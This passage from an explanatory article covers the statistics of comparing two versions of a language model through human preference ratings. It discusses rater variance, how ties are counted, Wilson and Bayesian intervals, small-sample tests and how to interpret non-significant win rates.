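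In psychology, this problem usually arises because a study has too few stimuli. In one area of research that Judd and colleagues cite, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Small model evaluations tend to have the opposite imbalance, with dozens of prompts and a handful of raters, but the mathematics is the same.

In the running example, the true win rate is 58% and personal win rates vary by 16 points. If five raters judged an unlimited number of prompts, the team would know each rater's personal win rate exactly, but it would still have only five numbers to generalize from. A standard t-test on those five numbers would reach significance about 14% of the time. Ten raters would raise this to about 30%, and reaching 80% power would take about 33 raters. Brysbaert and Stevens likewise note that with too few participants, the number of stimuli needed goes to infinity, and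 vice versa.

According to Judd and colleagues, adding raters helps more than adding prompts if raters vary more than prompts do. If the two vary about equally, it usually helps more to enlarge whichever sample is smaller. They also show that giving each rater different prompts is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, if each rater makes the same number of judgments in both designs. With 30 raters making 15 judgments each, a shared set contains 15 prompts and separate sets contain 450 in total. When 450 is too many to prepare, they suggest splitting the raters into three groups of ten, each with its own set of 15.

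New prompts are usually easy for a developer to get, while raters are expensive, so giving each rater a separate set of prompts is practical. But no two raters then judge the same pair of answers, so the developer can't measure their agreement. To make that possible, the developer can include a few shared prompts in every set and keep the rest different.

A team could also reduce rater variance by choosing raters who think alike. This raises power, but the result generalizes only to people of that kind, as Judd and colleagues warn about homogeneous samples in general.

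### More raters or more ratings per prompt

Published advice on whether to collect several ratings per item seems to conflict. Riley and colleagues found that results were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents, which takes the same number of ratings. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that many ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. It searched for the smallest budget at which a simulated comparison of two models became significant. When the measure was the average gap between a model's labels and people's labels, the best design used 50 or 100 ratings per item on six of seven datasets, and a single rating on the seventh.

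The studies reach different conclusions mostly because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average quality, and a second rating of the same document improves the estimate of an average less than a rating of a new document does. The other study measured how well a model reproduces the spread of human opinion about an item, such as how many people find a comment offensive, and a single rating can't show a spread. Riley's advice fits a side-by-side evaluation of two versions better, because that evaluation estimates an average preference. A team that collects one rating per prompt can still use many raters. By the variance formula, a fixed number of judgments gives the most precise estimate when the team spreads it over as many prompts and as many people as possible.

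Most of this work on ratings per item treated the ratings of one item as unrelated to those of the next, although the same people had usually rated both. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much that matters. They needed data with many ratings per item and a lasting identifier for each rater, which few public datasets have, and found three:

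- DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations
- a toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments, where groups of people rated batches of 20
- D3code, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness

Pandita and colleagues built simulated studies from these datasets by resampling, or repeatedly drawing items and ratings at random with replacement. One scheme drew a new set of raters for every item, which breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items. Another drew one set of raters and kept them for all the items. A third, made for the toxicity data, drew whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. In every simulation, one artificial model gave answers resampled from the human ratings, and a slightly worse one gave similar answers with a fraction altered at random. A good test should detect that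 the altered model is worse.

Keeping track of the raters made the difference harder to detect. On DICES, with 30% of the answers altered and 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored rater identity and 0.045 when it kept it. With only 20% altered, the difference in accuracy became significant at 25,000 ratings when rater identity was ignored, but not at any number up to 50,000 when it was kept. On the toxicity data, with 30% altered, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For some other measures, the number only doubled.

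These simulations compare each model's labels with human labels. Raters in them do not choose between two answers, so a team cannot use the fivefold increase to correct a preference test. The direction of the effect should carry over, because in both cases a rater's habits persist from one item to the next.

Lee appears to have found the opposite in votes from Chatbot Arena, where allowing for correlation within prompts left the margins of error practically unchanged, but nearly every prompt there had only one vote. When m is 1, the design effect is 1 even if two people judging the same prompt would have agreed perfectly. Lee also grouped the votes by prompt and not by voter, so the result is no evidence about whether frequent voters have lasting tastes, and it doesn't carry over to a developer whose five raters each judge 50 prompts.

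### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much rater variance can change a conclusion. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each, with no ties allowed. Twenty pairs compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5, another 20 compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 set to reason for longer, and 20 compared two DeepSeek models.

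The study analysed the votes with a mixed model, which estimates an average preference while allowing for differences between raters and between prompts. For rater a and story pair i, it sets

log-odds of preferring the newer model's story = β₀ + uᵢ + vₐ

Here β₀ is the overall preference, uᵢ is how far pair i departs from it, and vₐ is how far rater a departs from it. The model assumes that the u terms and the v terms each follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and fitting it estimates the two standard deviations.

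GPT-5 won 60.0% of the 140 votes in its first comparison with GPT-4o. If those votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68% and the result would be significant. The mixed model's interval runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%, so the result is not significant. About 32 independent votes would give an interval that wide. With the longer reasoning setting, GPT-5 won 62.9% of the votes, which was also not significant.

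Allowing for variation among story pairs but not among readers is misleading. When the study resampled pairs but kept the same seven readers, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of resamples. This is good evidence that these seven readers would, on balance, prefer GPT-5 on similar stories. It is much less certain that other readers would, because individual readers chose the reasoning model between 37% and 80% of the time across all 60 pairs.

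The study also reports the margins it could detect with 80% power: about 7 percentage points with all 420 votes pooled, 13 points for one pair of models, and 18 points for the difference between two such comparisons. Few evaluations report this. However, the calculation allows only for correlation within story pairs, so these margins are too small. The width of the mixed model's interval suggests that the detectable margin for one pair of models is closer to 24 points, or a win rate of about 74%.

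These results also give a rough idea of what ρ to expect. The rater variances for overall preference, converted from log-odds, correspond to intraclass correlations of about 0.05 to 0.14, so 0.1 is a plausible planning value for similar judgments. Taste probably matters more in judging fiction than in judging, say, the clarity of a maths explanation. Estimates from seven people are imprecise, and in six of the study's 18 analyses the estimated variance between story pairs was exactly zero, which is hard to believe. A developer that keeps rater identifiers from one evaluation to the next can pool the data to get a better estimate.

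### What low agreement between raters means

Evaluators often report how much raters agree when they judge the same prompt. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who chose answers by tossing coins would agree half the time. Measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. They are 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, alpha averaged 0.07 over the six questions that readers answered about each pair, and two readers gave the same answer 54% of the time.

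Low agreement means one person's verdict on one prompt is weak evidence of how others would judge it. A single reader's estimated reliability in the study was 0.08, meaning that only 8% of the variation in a reader's votes reflected differences between pairs that readers in general would recognize. Averaging all seven readers' votes raised this to 0.33. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 46 readers per pair. A team that wants to know which particular answers improved, perhaps to choose training examples, therefore needs many raters per prompt or much clearer differences.

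Raters can share a strong overall preference even when kappa is low. Suppose every rater picks the new version 75% of the time, at random and regardless of the prompt. Two raters then agree on 62.5% of prompts, which is exactly what chance predicts for people who favour one side that often, so kappa is 0. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (Raj, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which ten raters compared a purpose-built system for supervising students with a plain chatbot. Of their 300 verdicts, 75% favoured the purpose-built system and 7% the chatbot, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.11.

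Raters can also disagree about individual items and still rank systems similarly overall. In Riley and colleagues' English–Chinese data, the average rank correlation between translators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that raters were careless. Careless raters, vague instructions, closely matched answers and real differences in taste can all produce the same kappa. The story study found few signs of carelessness. Readers kept a steady pace, most were consistent in which qualities drove their overall choice, and all seven agreed on three pairs. In an earlier study that used the same rating scale on stories of more uneven quality, the average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60, compared with a projected 0.27 for five readers in the story study. Agreement tends to fall as the things being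 compared become more alike, so a developer should expect it to be low for two versions of one model.

The more raters agree, the less information each extra judgment on the same prompt adds. If five raters always agreed, their 250 judgments on 50 prompts would give no more information about the average preference than 50 judgments from one of them. Low agreement makes judgments on the same prompt less redundant, but it shows little about whether each rater leans consistently towards one version, which is the problem that matters most with a small panel. The team has to compare the raters' individual win rates to see that.

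### One unusual rater

One of the ten raters in Raj's study, D, scored both systems near the bottom of the 1-to-5 scale, giving the purpose-built system 1.33 and the chatbot 1.17. The averages over all ten raters were 4.08 and 1.23. Raj kept D in the main results and also reported the averages without D, 4.39 and 1.23, so readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on this one rater.

Raj attributes the low kappa to D as well. D probably contributed, but the lopsided verdicts would have made kappa low anyway. More raters would not fix the study's other weaknesses. Everyone watched demonstrations of the same five scenarios, and two of the published average scores, 0.8 and 0.9, are below the scale's minimum of 1, so some entries must be wrong.

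One outlier among ten raters hardly matters when the gap is almost three points, but one among five can decide the result when the win rate is 58%. Suppose the five raters gave the new version 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4 wins out of ten. The total is 29 out of 50, but without the first rater it is 20 out of 40, a tie. The first rater should still be counted, since they may represent a fifth of the product's users. Teams should exclude raters only for reasons set in advance, such as failing an attention check, and never for disagreeing with the rest. Reporting each rater's wins separately takes one line and lets readers see how much of the 58% came from one person.

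## Calculating the effect size, interval and p-value

To compare the versions, a team needs a measure of the difference between them, an interval around it, and a test of whether the true difference could be zero. The choice of measure, interval method and test sometimes affects whether a result is significant, so the team should make these choices before looking at the ratings.

### Wins, losses and ties

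Suppose raters declared 30 ties, so the team needed 80 comparisons to get its 50 decisive judgments. The 29 wins, 21 losses and 30 ties then give several numbers, depending on how the ties are counted.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if wins and losses were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties dropped | 29/50 | 58% | 50% |
| Win rate, ties split | (29 + 15)/80 | 55% | 50% |
| Wins as a share of all comparisons | 29/80 | 36% | 31% |
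| Net preference | (29 − 21)/80 | 10 points | 0 |

Net preference is the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost. It is always twice the new version's margin over 50% when ties are split evenly between the two versions. Dropping the ties gives a larger margin (8 points instead of 5) because it leaves out the people who saw no difference.

All of these conventions are in use. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives half a point for a tie. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This does little harm there because only 10 of 357 pairs tied, but it would be risky in a preference test with many ties. A team that forgot that its 80 comparisons included ties, and tested 29 wins in 80 against 50%, would get a p-value of about 0.02 and conclude that the new version was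 worse.

Lee recalculated the Chatbot Arena margins under different conventions for ties. The tenth-percentile margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with ties split and 0.093 with every tie counted against one of the two models. Lee calculates that the margin with ties split takes about 60% more comparisons to detect than the margin with ties dropped. This is probably an overestimate, because Lee treats every comparison as a coin toss, whereas a split tie is always worth half a point and so adds almost no noise. A tie rate of 21% would shrink the margin from 0.133 to 0.105, but should require only about 27% more comparisons.

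Ties hardly affect the p-value. If a and b are the shares of comparisons that each product wins, Quirk's, a market-research publication, gives the variance of the net preference as [a + b − (a − b)²]/(n − 1). Under the null hypothesis a equals b, and the test statistic becomes almost exactly (wins − losses)/√(wins + losses), which doesn't include ties. The statistic is 1.12 with the 30 ties and 1.13 without them.

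It seems better to leave ties out of the significance test and let them reduce the effect size. Some statisticians object that a tie is evidence of no difference and should count in favour of the null hypothesis. If the team gave 15 ties to each version and tested 44 wins in 80, the p-value would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. But that test treats each tie as a coin toss, even though the rater made a definite judgement.

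A tie can also mean more than one thing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes pairs on which people have no clear preference, where a tie is the right answer, from pairs on which people agree which response is better, where a judge that declares a tie loses information. Tired human raters may lose information in the same way. A team should therefore report the number of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

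### Mean differences and Cohen's d

When raters score each answer, the natural effect size is the mean difference. The team subtracts the old version's score from the new version's on each prompt and averages the results. Anyone who knows the scale can easily understand a result such as "up 0.3 points on a five-point scale".

Researchers who want to compare studies with different scales often convert the mean difference to Cohen's d. For paired data, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula

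d_z = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

where the z is a reminder that the calculation uses differences and not the original scores. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise ratio and notes that it equals t/√n, where t is the statistic from a paired t-test and n is the number of pairs. If 50 prompts give a mean difference of 0.3 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, then d_z is 0.25, t is 1.77 and p is about 0.08.

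Another form of d divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If both versions' scores vary equally, the two forms of d agree only when the correlation between the versions' scores is 0.5. A paper that reports "d = 0.25" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which form it used.

The larger problem is that d depends on how many ratings the researchers averaged first. Brysbaert and Stevens show this with the 16-millisecond effect in their word-recognition data. When they divided the effect by the spread of single responses, d was 0.087. When they first averaged each person's responses, d was 0.19 with 20 words, 0.39 with 80 and 0.87 with all 420. The effect was still 16 milliseconds, but d rose because averaging removed noise from the spread it was divided by.

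The same thing happens with ratings of model answers. Suppose the differences have a variance of 1.44, of which 0.24 comes from real variation between prompts and 1.20 from disagreement between raters on the same prompt. Averaging the ratings of k raters on each prompt divides only the 1.20 by k.

| Raters averaged per prompt | Mean difference | Standard deviation | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
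| 5 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

By Cohen's usual labels, the effect is small in the first row and medium in the last, though users would notice no difference between the two. Averaging over prompts can raise d in the same way. A chart of d over several releases could rise just because the developer hired more raters each time.

Win rates have a milder form of this problem. If each rater independently prefers the new version 58% of the time on every prompt, and a majority of five raters decides each prompt, the new version will win about 65% of prompts. A win rate from majority votes therefore isn't comparable with one from single votes. For single votes, d adds nothing useful to the win rate, because it is roughly twice the amount by which the win rate exceeds 50%. With 29 wins in 50, for example, d is 0.16.

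### The running example as 50 independent judgments

The simplest test of 29 wins in 50 is the exact binomial test, which here is the same as the sign test. MathWorld's *Sign Test* describes counting the positive differences among the non-zero ones and comparing that count with a binomial distribution with a probability of one half. A fair coin gives 29 or more heads in 50 tosses 16.1% of the time. The team could not assume in advance that the new version was at least as good, so it doubles this figure to cover both directions, which gives p = 0.32.

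The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed win rate p̂, which gives 44.3% to 71.7%. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve, and it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one.

The Wilson interval corrects the second weakness. It includes every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from p itself. Solving that condition gives

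centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p̂ = 0.58 and n = 50, the centre is 57.4% and the half-width is 13.2 points, so the interval runs from 44% to 71%. The centre is slightly nearer to 50% than the observed rate is.

The two methods almost agree here, but they differ more as results become more lopsided. For 48 wins in 50, the textbook interval runs from 91% to 101%, which is impossible, and the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 99%. For ten wins in ten, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that ten judgments are enough to prove the new version always wins. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

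Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often each method's interval contains the true success rate. They drew true rates at random between 0 and 100% and simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size. So did Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that all rates are equally likely and update it with the data. For the running example, the Bayesian interval is also 44% to 71%.

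Miller recommends the textbook interval for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works there. They object to using it on the small, specialized tests that are becoming common. The textbook interval also works fairly well for comparing successive versions of one model, because their win rates tend to be near 50%. With 50 judgments and a true rate of exactly 50%, the textbook and Wilson intervals both contain the true rate 93.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is still worth using routinely, because it takes no extra work and never gives an absurd result, such as a win rate above 100%.

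An exact test and a Wilson interval can disagree in borderline cases. With 32 wins in 50, the 95% interval starts at 50.1% and so just excludes an even split, but the exact p-value is 0.065. They differ because the exact test is stricter than its nominal 5% level. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.049 for 32 wins, which agrees with the interval, and 0.26 for 29 wins.

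*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard where the choice of statistical test changes whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 percentage points on a 10,042-question benchmark. An approximate test gave p = 0.049, and an exact test gave p = 0.054. A team that picks its test after seeing both p-values can therefore choose whether to report the difference as significant.

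### The same result from five raters

If five raters made ten judgments each and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the standard error becomes

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50 × 1.9) = 0.096

or 9.6 percentage points instead of 7.0. The multiplier changes too. The figure of 1.96 is right when the amount of variation is known, but here the team would have to learn how much raters differ from only five of them. The t distribution allows for this. It has 4 degrees of freedom (the number of raters minus one), and its multiplier is 2.78. The interval is 58% ± 26.7 points, or **31% to 85%**, and the p-value rises to about 0.45.

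| Assumption | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent judgments | 44% to 71% | 0.32 |
| Five raters, correlation of 0.1, 4 degrees of freedom | 31% to 85% | 0.45 |

Much of the extra width comes from the small number of raters. If the team knew the correlation was exactly 0.1, it could keep the multiplier of 1.96 and get an interval of 39% to 77%. With three raters the multiplier would be 4.30, and with two it would be 12.7, which would make the interval too wide to be useful.

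A team with the actual data doesn't need to assume a correlation and can treat each rater's win rate as a single observation. The five raters described earlier gave the new version 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4 wins. Their win rates have a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so the standard error is 19.2/√5, or 8.6 points. The interval is 34% to 82% and p is 0.41.

This calculation can make the result look much more certain than it is when the raters happen to agree. If they had given 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5 wins, the total would still be 29, but the interval would shrink to between 52% and 64% and the p-value to 0.016. Even five raters with identical tastes would usually have more varied win counts, because a win rate based on ten judgments has a standard deviation of about 16 points from chance alone. It is safer to calculate the interval for independent judgments as well and report the wider of the two.

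Miller's method for related observations, clustered standard errors, is calculated from how far each group's total is from the total expected from the overall average. For the raters with 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4 wins, it gives a standard error of 7.7 points. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 43% to 73%, barely wider than if the judgments were independent. The method needs many more than five groups to work well.

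Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated tests whose questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In small samples, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors didn't contain the true rate often enough. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups did so at every sample size they tried.

A team should change that model's settings before applying it to raters. The model describes similarity within groups with a parameter d, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 1/(1 + d). Its default assumption about d gives a median correlation of about 0.6. That may suit questions about one passage, where one misreading of the text leads to wrong answers on most of them. But a correlation of 0.1 is plausible for raters' preferences, and the default assumption puts the probability of a correlation that low or lower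 at about 1 in 8,000. Data from only five raters can't do much to correct such a strong assumption.

### Three tests for scores on a scale

When raters score both versions on the same prompts, the usual significance tests are the paired t-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the permutation test. All three are calculated from the difference in score on each prompt.

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. It assumes that the mean difference would be roughly normally distributed over repeated studies. Individual scores don't need to be normally distributed, but with few prompts, one or two extreme scores can distort the result.

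The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Even an extreme difference counts only as the largest rank. *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test* recommends it when the differences are symmetrically but not normally distributed, and the sign test when they aren't symmetric.

If the version labels meant nothing, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The permutation test therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the resulting mean difference is at least as large as the real one. It doesn't rely on a normal curve, but it does assume that swapping the labels would not have changed the pattern of scores at all.

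These tests can give very different results. Suppose the new version scores one point higher on 30 prompts, the same on ten, and three points lower on another ten, perhaps because it occasionally invents a fact.

| Test | What it compares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 30 wins against 10 losses | 0.002 |
| Wilcoxon | Ranks of the gains and losses | 0.43 |
| Paired t-test or permutation test | A mean difference of zero | 1.0 |

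Each p-value is correct for what its test measures. The new version is better on most prompts but no better on average. The differences are far from symmetric, so the Wilcoxon result is hard to interpret. A side-by-side evaluation of the same answers would give a 75% win rate but would not show that the losses were three times as large as the wins. The t-test or permutation test is the best fit for a reported mean difference because both concern the mean.

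All three tests treat prompts as independent, so they understate the uncertainty when a few raters score everything. Averaging each rater's differences and testing the averages solves this, but with five raters the Wilcoxon and permutation tests then have only 32 possible combinations of signs. Even if all five raters favour the new version, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so neither test can reach significance at the 0.05 level. With six raters the minimum is 0.031. The t-test has no such limit, but only because it assumes that the raters' averages are normally distributed.

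### Simulations below 100 items

Arawjo tested how well such methods perform with 15 to 100 items, which covers most small human studies. The simulations used pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. Some used invented distributions, including ones chosen to be difficult, and others took small samples from large sets of real benchmark results.

On the five-point ratings, the choice of test mattered little. When the versions were equally good, the paired t-test gave a false positive 4.7% of the time, Wilcoxon 4.1% and the permutation test 2.7%. When there was a real difference, they detected it 49%, 47% and 43% of the time. On continuous scores, all three detected it about 54% of the time. Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon because it is slightly cautious in small samples, doesn't assume a normal distribution and is familiar to many scientists. These advantages are modest,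 and a team that cares about the average score could reasonably choose the t-test.

For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. McNemar's test ignores items that both models passed or both failed and checks whether the rest split evenly, which is the same calculation as for wins and losses with ties dropped. The exact version was very conservative, with a false alarm rate of 1.0% and power of 28%. The mid-p version raised these to 1.9% and 33%, and it agreed with the recommended confidence interval more often than the Wilcoxon test did.

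Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items, although many researchers consider them safe when they don't want to assume a normal curve. To make a bootstrap interval, a computer draws thousands of new samples from the observed data, calculates the result for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. A small sample contains too little of the variation that this resampling is supposed to reproduce.

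For pass-or-fail comparisons of two systems on invented data, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real benchmark results, it did so 83% of the time with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. For differences between five-point ratings, the bootstrap interval contained the true difference about 94% of the time with 50 items, compared with 95% for the t interval. A published bootstrap interval from 50 rated prompts is therefore probably a little too narrow, and one from 15 pass-or-fail results is unreliable.

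Arawjo also gives an example with real data, comparing eight prompts for a small model that sorted support tickets. In samples of 20 tickets, the ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference between two prompts contained the true value 88% of the time. The BCa interval, intended as an improvement, contained it only 82% of the time.

### Where the recommendations differ

For a single win rate, the most important case here, Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval, and both found bootstrap intervals too narrow in small samples. They disagree about which interval to use for the difference in pass rates when each version has its own pass-or-fail result on every item.

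| Data | Bowyer and colleagues | Arawjo |
|---|---|---|
| One win rate | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Wilson interval |
| Pass or fail for both versions | Bayesian paired interval | Bonett–Price interval |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 for both versions | No specific recommendation | Bayesian interval for the mean difference |

The Bonett–Price interval is a textbook interval with a small adjustment to the counts. In its worst scenario, it contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian paired interval. It also gave fewer false alarms (1.2% against 2.3%) and ran about 80 times faster. However, the Bayesian interval detected real differences 24% of the time, compared with 20% for Bonett–Price.

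The disagreement comes mostly from the studies' different aims. Bowyer and colleagues judged methods by their average performance, on data generated by the same kind of model their Bayesian method assumes. Arawjo gave more weight to the worst case, included very lopsided data, and wanted software that picks a method without supervision. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. For a team with 50 items, either interval is defensible, and the difference between them is much smaller than the effect of ignoring that five raters supplied all the judgments.

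Kotawala seems to contradict both by recommending a paired bootstrap for graded scores, but tested it with 500 items, where its false-alarm rate was within a percentage point of 5%. The advice suits automatic benchmarks, but the test doesn't show that the method is safe for 50 human ratings.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

Kotawala warns mainly about planning. Suppose a team expects the new version to pass 65% of prompts and the old one 60%, and will run both on the same prompts. Versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the two versions' results are correlated, say at r = 0.3. Pairing the results by prompt cancels some of the noise, so the team needs fewer prompts than it would with a separate set for each version.

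Multiplying the sample size from a calculator for unpaired data by 1 − r can make a study too small. In Kotawala's example, the calculator gives 736, and 736 × 0.7 is 515, but the study needs 1,028 prompts. With 515, its power would be about 51% instead of the intended 80%.

If each version's result has variance v and the two results have correlation r, their difference has a variance of about 2v(1 − r), because both versions contribute noise. The shortcut mistakenly uses v(1 − r), omitting the factor of two. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's sample size to the correct one approaches one half as the versions become more alike. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the median ratio was 0.5002.

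Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to a formula in Cohen's textbook, the program G*Power and R's pwr package. The attribution to R is doubtful, since the package's function for two proportions already accounts for both versions' noise and should give about 1,470 per version. Multiplying 1,470 by 0.7 to adjust for the correlation gives 1,029, the correct figure. A team can check its own calculator by entering 65% and 60%. If the answer is near 736, the team needs to double it before adjusting for the correlation.

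Sample sizes for win rates don't need adjusting for correlation, because a rater who picks a winner has already compared the two versions.

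## Interpreting a positive difference that is not significant

The new version won 29 of 50 judgments against the old version, with a p-value of 0.32. On this evidence it is more likely to be better than worse, but very different true win rates could easily have produced this result, so the judgments don't show that the new version is better or that the two are equal.

| True win rate | Chance of exactly 29 wins in 50 |
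|---|---|
| 45% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 58% | 11% |
| 65% | 7% |
| 70% | 2% |

Exactly 29 wins is slightly more probable if the new version's true win rate is 65% than if the versions are equal. The result is most probable if the true rate is 58%, but even then it is less than twice as probable as it would be if the versions were equal. It therefore gives people little reason to change their minds, whether they thought the versions were equal or the new one was much better.

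### Why the versions may still differ

The most common mistake is to read a non-significant result as showing no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticize doctors for calling trials with non-significant results "negative". They cite a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

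In one of their examples, a trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy, in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A team makes the same mistake if it considers a 55% win rate worthwhile, collects 50 judgments instead of 785, and reports that raters saw no difference.

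This mistake can delay a real improvement. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five were significant on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the value of streptokinase because most trials had seemed to fail.

Researchers still make this error, although the warning is well known. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* quotes a 2019 *Nature* commentary's advice never to conclude "no difference" from a p-value above 0.05. It also criticizes a later study of infected salmon for rejecting three hypotheses because its results were not significant. Lee, an AI researcher, makes the same point about human preference tests and advises teams to call a comparison "underpowered" when the required number of judgments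 exceeds the budget.

Altman and Bland add that the burden of proof can depend on the subject. It is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is good evidence for it, but a lack of clear evidence that something is harmful is not enough to call it safe. If raters flag dangerous advice in three of 50 answers from the new version and one of 50 from the old version, the difference is far from significant, but the team should still investigate before releasing the new version.

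### Comparing the interval with the difference that matters

The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value here because the team can compare it with a threshold it chose in advance. For example, the team might decide that only a win rate of at least 55% would justify switching, and that it would treat the two versions as practically equal if the win rate is between 45% and 55%.

| Result | 95% interval | Interpretation |
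|---|---|---|
| 130 wins in 200 | 58% to 71% | Better by enough to matter |
| 116 wins in 200 | 51% to 65% | Better, but perhaps not by enough |
| 1,050 wins in 2,000 | 50.3% to 54.7% | Better, but not by enough |
| 1,000 wins in 2,000 | 48% to 52% | No difference that matters |
| 29 wins in 50 | 44% to 71% | Inconclusive |
| 80 wins in 200 | 33% to 47% | Worse |

The second and next-to-last rows both have a 58% win rate, but only the larger study shows that the new version is better. The third row's result is significant and the fourth's is not, but both should lead the team to keep the old version because both rule out a win rate of 55%.

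The data in the running example make only extreme win rates implausible, so the new version is probably neither far better nor far worse than the old one. If five raters supplied the judgments, the interval widens to 31% to 85%, which doesn't rule out either possibility.

### The probability that the new version is better

Most readers want to know how likely it is that the new version is better. They sometimes subtract the p-value from 1 and get 68%, which is wrong because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the versions are equal. Bayesian statistics can give the probability they want, but only if the team states how plausible it considered each win rate before seeing the data. This starting assumption is called the prior, and updating it with the data gives the posterior.

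The usual prior for a win rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It is equivalent to starting with *a* imaginary wins and *b* imaginary losses, then adding the real ones. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After 29 wins and 21 losses it becomes Beta(30, 22), which gives a probability of about 87% that the true win rate exceeds 50%.

A sceptical team might choose a Beta(50, 50) prior, which is equivalent to 100 earlier judgments split evenly. This prior puts 95% of its probability between about 40% and 60%. The posterior is then Beta(79, 71), and the probability that the new version is better falls to about 74%. The best estimate of the win rate is 52.7%, a third of the way from 50% to the observed 58%, because the prior has twice the weight of the data.

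An optimistic team might choose Beta(55, 45) because its earlier releases were usually improvements.

| Prior | Chance of being better, before the data | After 29 wins in 50 | Chance the true rate is at least 55% | Chance of being better, five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 87% | 66% | 79% |
| Sceptical, Beta(50, 50) | 50% | 74% | 28% | 65% |
| Optimistic, Beta(55, 45) | 84% | 93% | 60% | 90% |

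The last column assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1, so the 50 judgments carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. Accounting for uncertainty about the correlation would move these figures slightly closer to what the team believed beforehand.

All three teams should choose the new version if they have to pick one. They would disagree about whether it is better by enough to matter, because their probabilities for that range from 28% to 66%. The evaluation raised the optimistic team's probability that the new version is better from 84% to 93%, so the 93% alone makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A published probability of this kind is hard to interpret without the prior.

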